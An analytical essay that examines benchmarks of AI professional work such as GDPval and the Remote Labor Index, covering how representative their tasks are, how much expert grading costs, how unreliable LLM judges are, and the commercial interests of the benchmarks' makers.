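Results depend heavily on the setting and the standard for success. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects were longer than GDPval's tasks and involved far more video, 3D modelling and design, and the agent's complete work had to satisfy a client. Both results could be accurate, but an employer could not have predicted either one from the other.

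Task length alone doesn't explain the gap. Models won less often on GDPval tasks that took humans longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Some coding and digital art that takes a professional hours takes a model minutes, but a model may be unable to transcribe music that a musician could transcribe quickly.

### Finished products and everyday requests

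Makers of these tests often describe them as measures of "real-world" work. The tasks do come from real work, but they may be quite different from what people ask deployed models to do. Only about a third of consumer ChatGPT requests concern work, and many of the writing requests are for changes to text the user has supplied. GDPval requires a complete product that would take an expert most of a day. The Remote Labor Index includes designing a building and animating an advertisement, which few people probably ask a chatbot to do.

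The mismatch is partly deliberate. Patwardhan and colleagues want to measure what models could do before people use them for it, because adoption data can lag years behind a technology's abilities. This is a good reason to include work that hardly appears in usage logs, but it also makes a GDPval score better evidence about possible uses than about present ones.

A test of whole projects can also miss much of a model's value. A designer might save hours by having a model name files, write captions and suggest layouts, even if the model could not complete a design project alone. Mazeika and colleagues aimed to measure full automation and accept that other tests better measure help with parts of a job.

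OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark, contains 525 conversations between clinicians and a version of ChatGPT made for them, and physicians wrote the rubrics. Mercor notes, however, that about a third of the cases are deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and that OpenAI selected examples that were hard for its own models. The questions are closer than exam questions to what clinicians type, but they are not a representative sample of it.

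### Complete briefs and missing conversations

GDPval's reviewers had to confirm that another person in the occupation could finish each task with the information supplied. Graders later judged about 89% of the tasks to be well specified.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that requests at work are often less complete than those in their benchmark. To test how much this matters, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain figures or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The original scores therefore probably overstate how well it would handle a hurried request from a colleague.

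The Remote Labor Index has a similar limitation. It excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Each brief came from the freelancer who had finished the job, and may include details that the client mentioned only halfway through. Such a brief would be easier to follow than the one the freelancer started with.

Later benchmarks include some of the conversation that earlier ones lacked. In RedlineBench, by the law firm Crosby and the data company micro1, a model negotiates contracts over four alternating turns. In τ³-Banking, by Sierra and Princeton University, a model has to help a bank's customers while following procedures spread across about 700 documents. In Mercor's runs, another language model plays the customer, which is cheap and easy to repeat. But simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial did better than real people, so simulated customers may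 also be too easy to help.

No general benchmark can include everything that an organisation's staff know about how it works. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but in the same month Hong found that it did none of Epoch AI's own tasks to the standard of an Epoch AI employee.

### The price of expert graders

Human grading makes these tests expensive to repeat. GDPval's graders made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Even at OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour, grading one model would cost more than $79,000. The Remote Labor Index is much cheaper to grade because its evaluators look for reasons to reject the work, which takes only 11.4 minutes on average. Three evaluators can each review all 240 projects in about 137 hours of combined work. As agents improve and their faults become subtler, 11 minutes may not be enough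 to judge a project that took a freelancer a week.

An LLM judge would cost far less than human experts. On GDPval, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. But it agreed with them less often on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own work. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

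The Center for AI Safety had a worse experience when it built a judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until it gave older models about the same pass rate as human evaluators did, and then tried it on newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

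The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It made mistakes partly because it didn't inspect the files properly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice these flaws.

This is a reason for caution about scores from APEX and Mercor's version of GDPval, which both depend on LLM judges. Their rankings are probably more trustworthy than their percentages. The problem may be smaller for APEX-1, because a judge can read a memo more easily than inspect a building. Mercor could settle the matter by having experts regrade a sample of the newest models' work and publishing both sets of scores.

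### Makers with something to sell

The makers of all three benchmarks have a commercial interest in AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that model as the state of the art in professional work, an area that OpenAI's own benchmark helped to define. OpenAI did publish results in which a competitor came first, and it released 220 tasks, which lets other organisations run the test. But the released tasks are also the easiest for model developers to train on.

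Mercor's position is more awkward because it also sells training data. The page that ranks models on APEX offers more than 50,000 training tasks built by the same network of experts. A model builder that buys these tasks might do better on APEX just because they resemble the test, even if no test items leak. Mercor sensibly keeps most of APEX private to prevent training on it, and publishes sample tasks and its scoring code, but none of this shows whether its customers have an advantage. Mercor could help by disclosing which of the ranked models' builders have bought its data.

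A non-profit helped make the Remote Labor Index, but staff at Scale AI, which also sells training data, run the human grading. Outsiders can inspect the grading software and ten projects, which are too few to check the overall results. The other 230 are secret to keep them out of models' training data, so an independent check would require a trusted outside group to regrade some of them in private.
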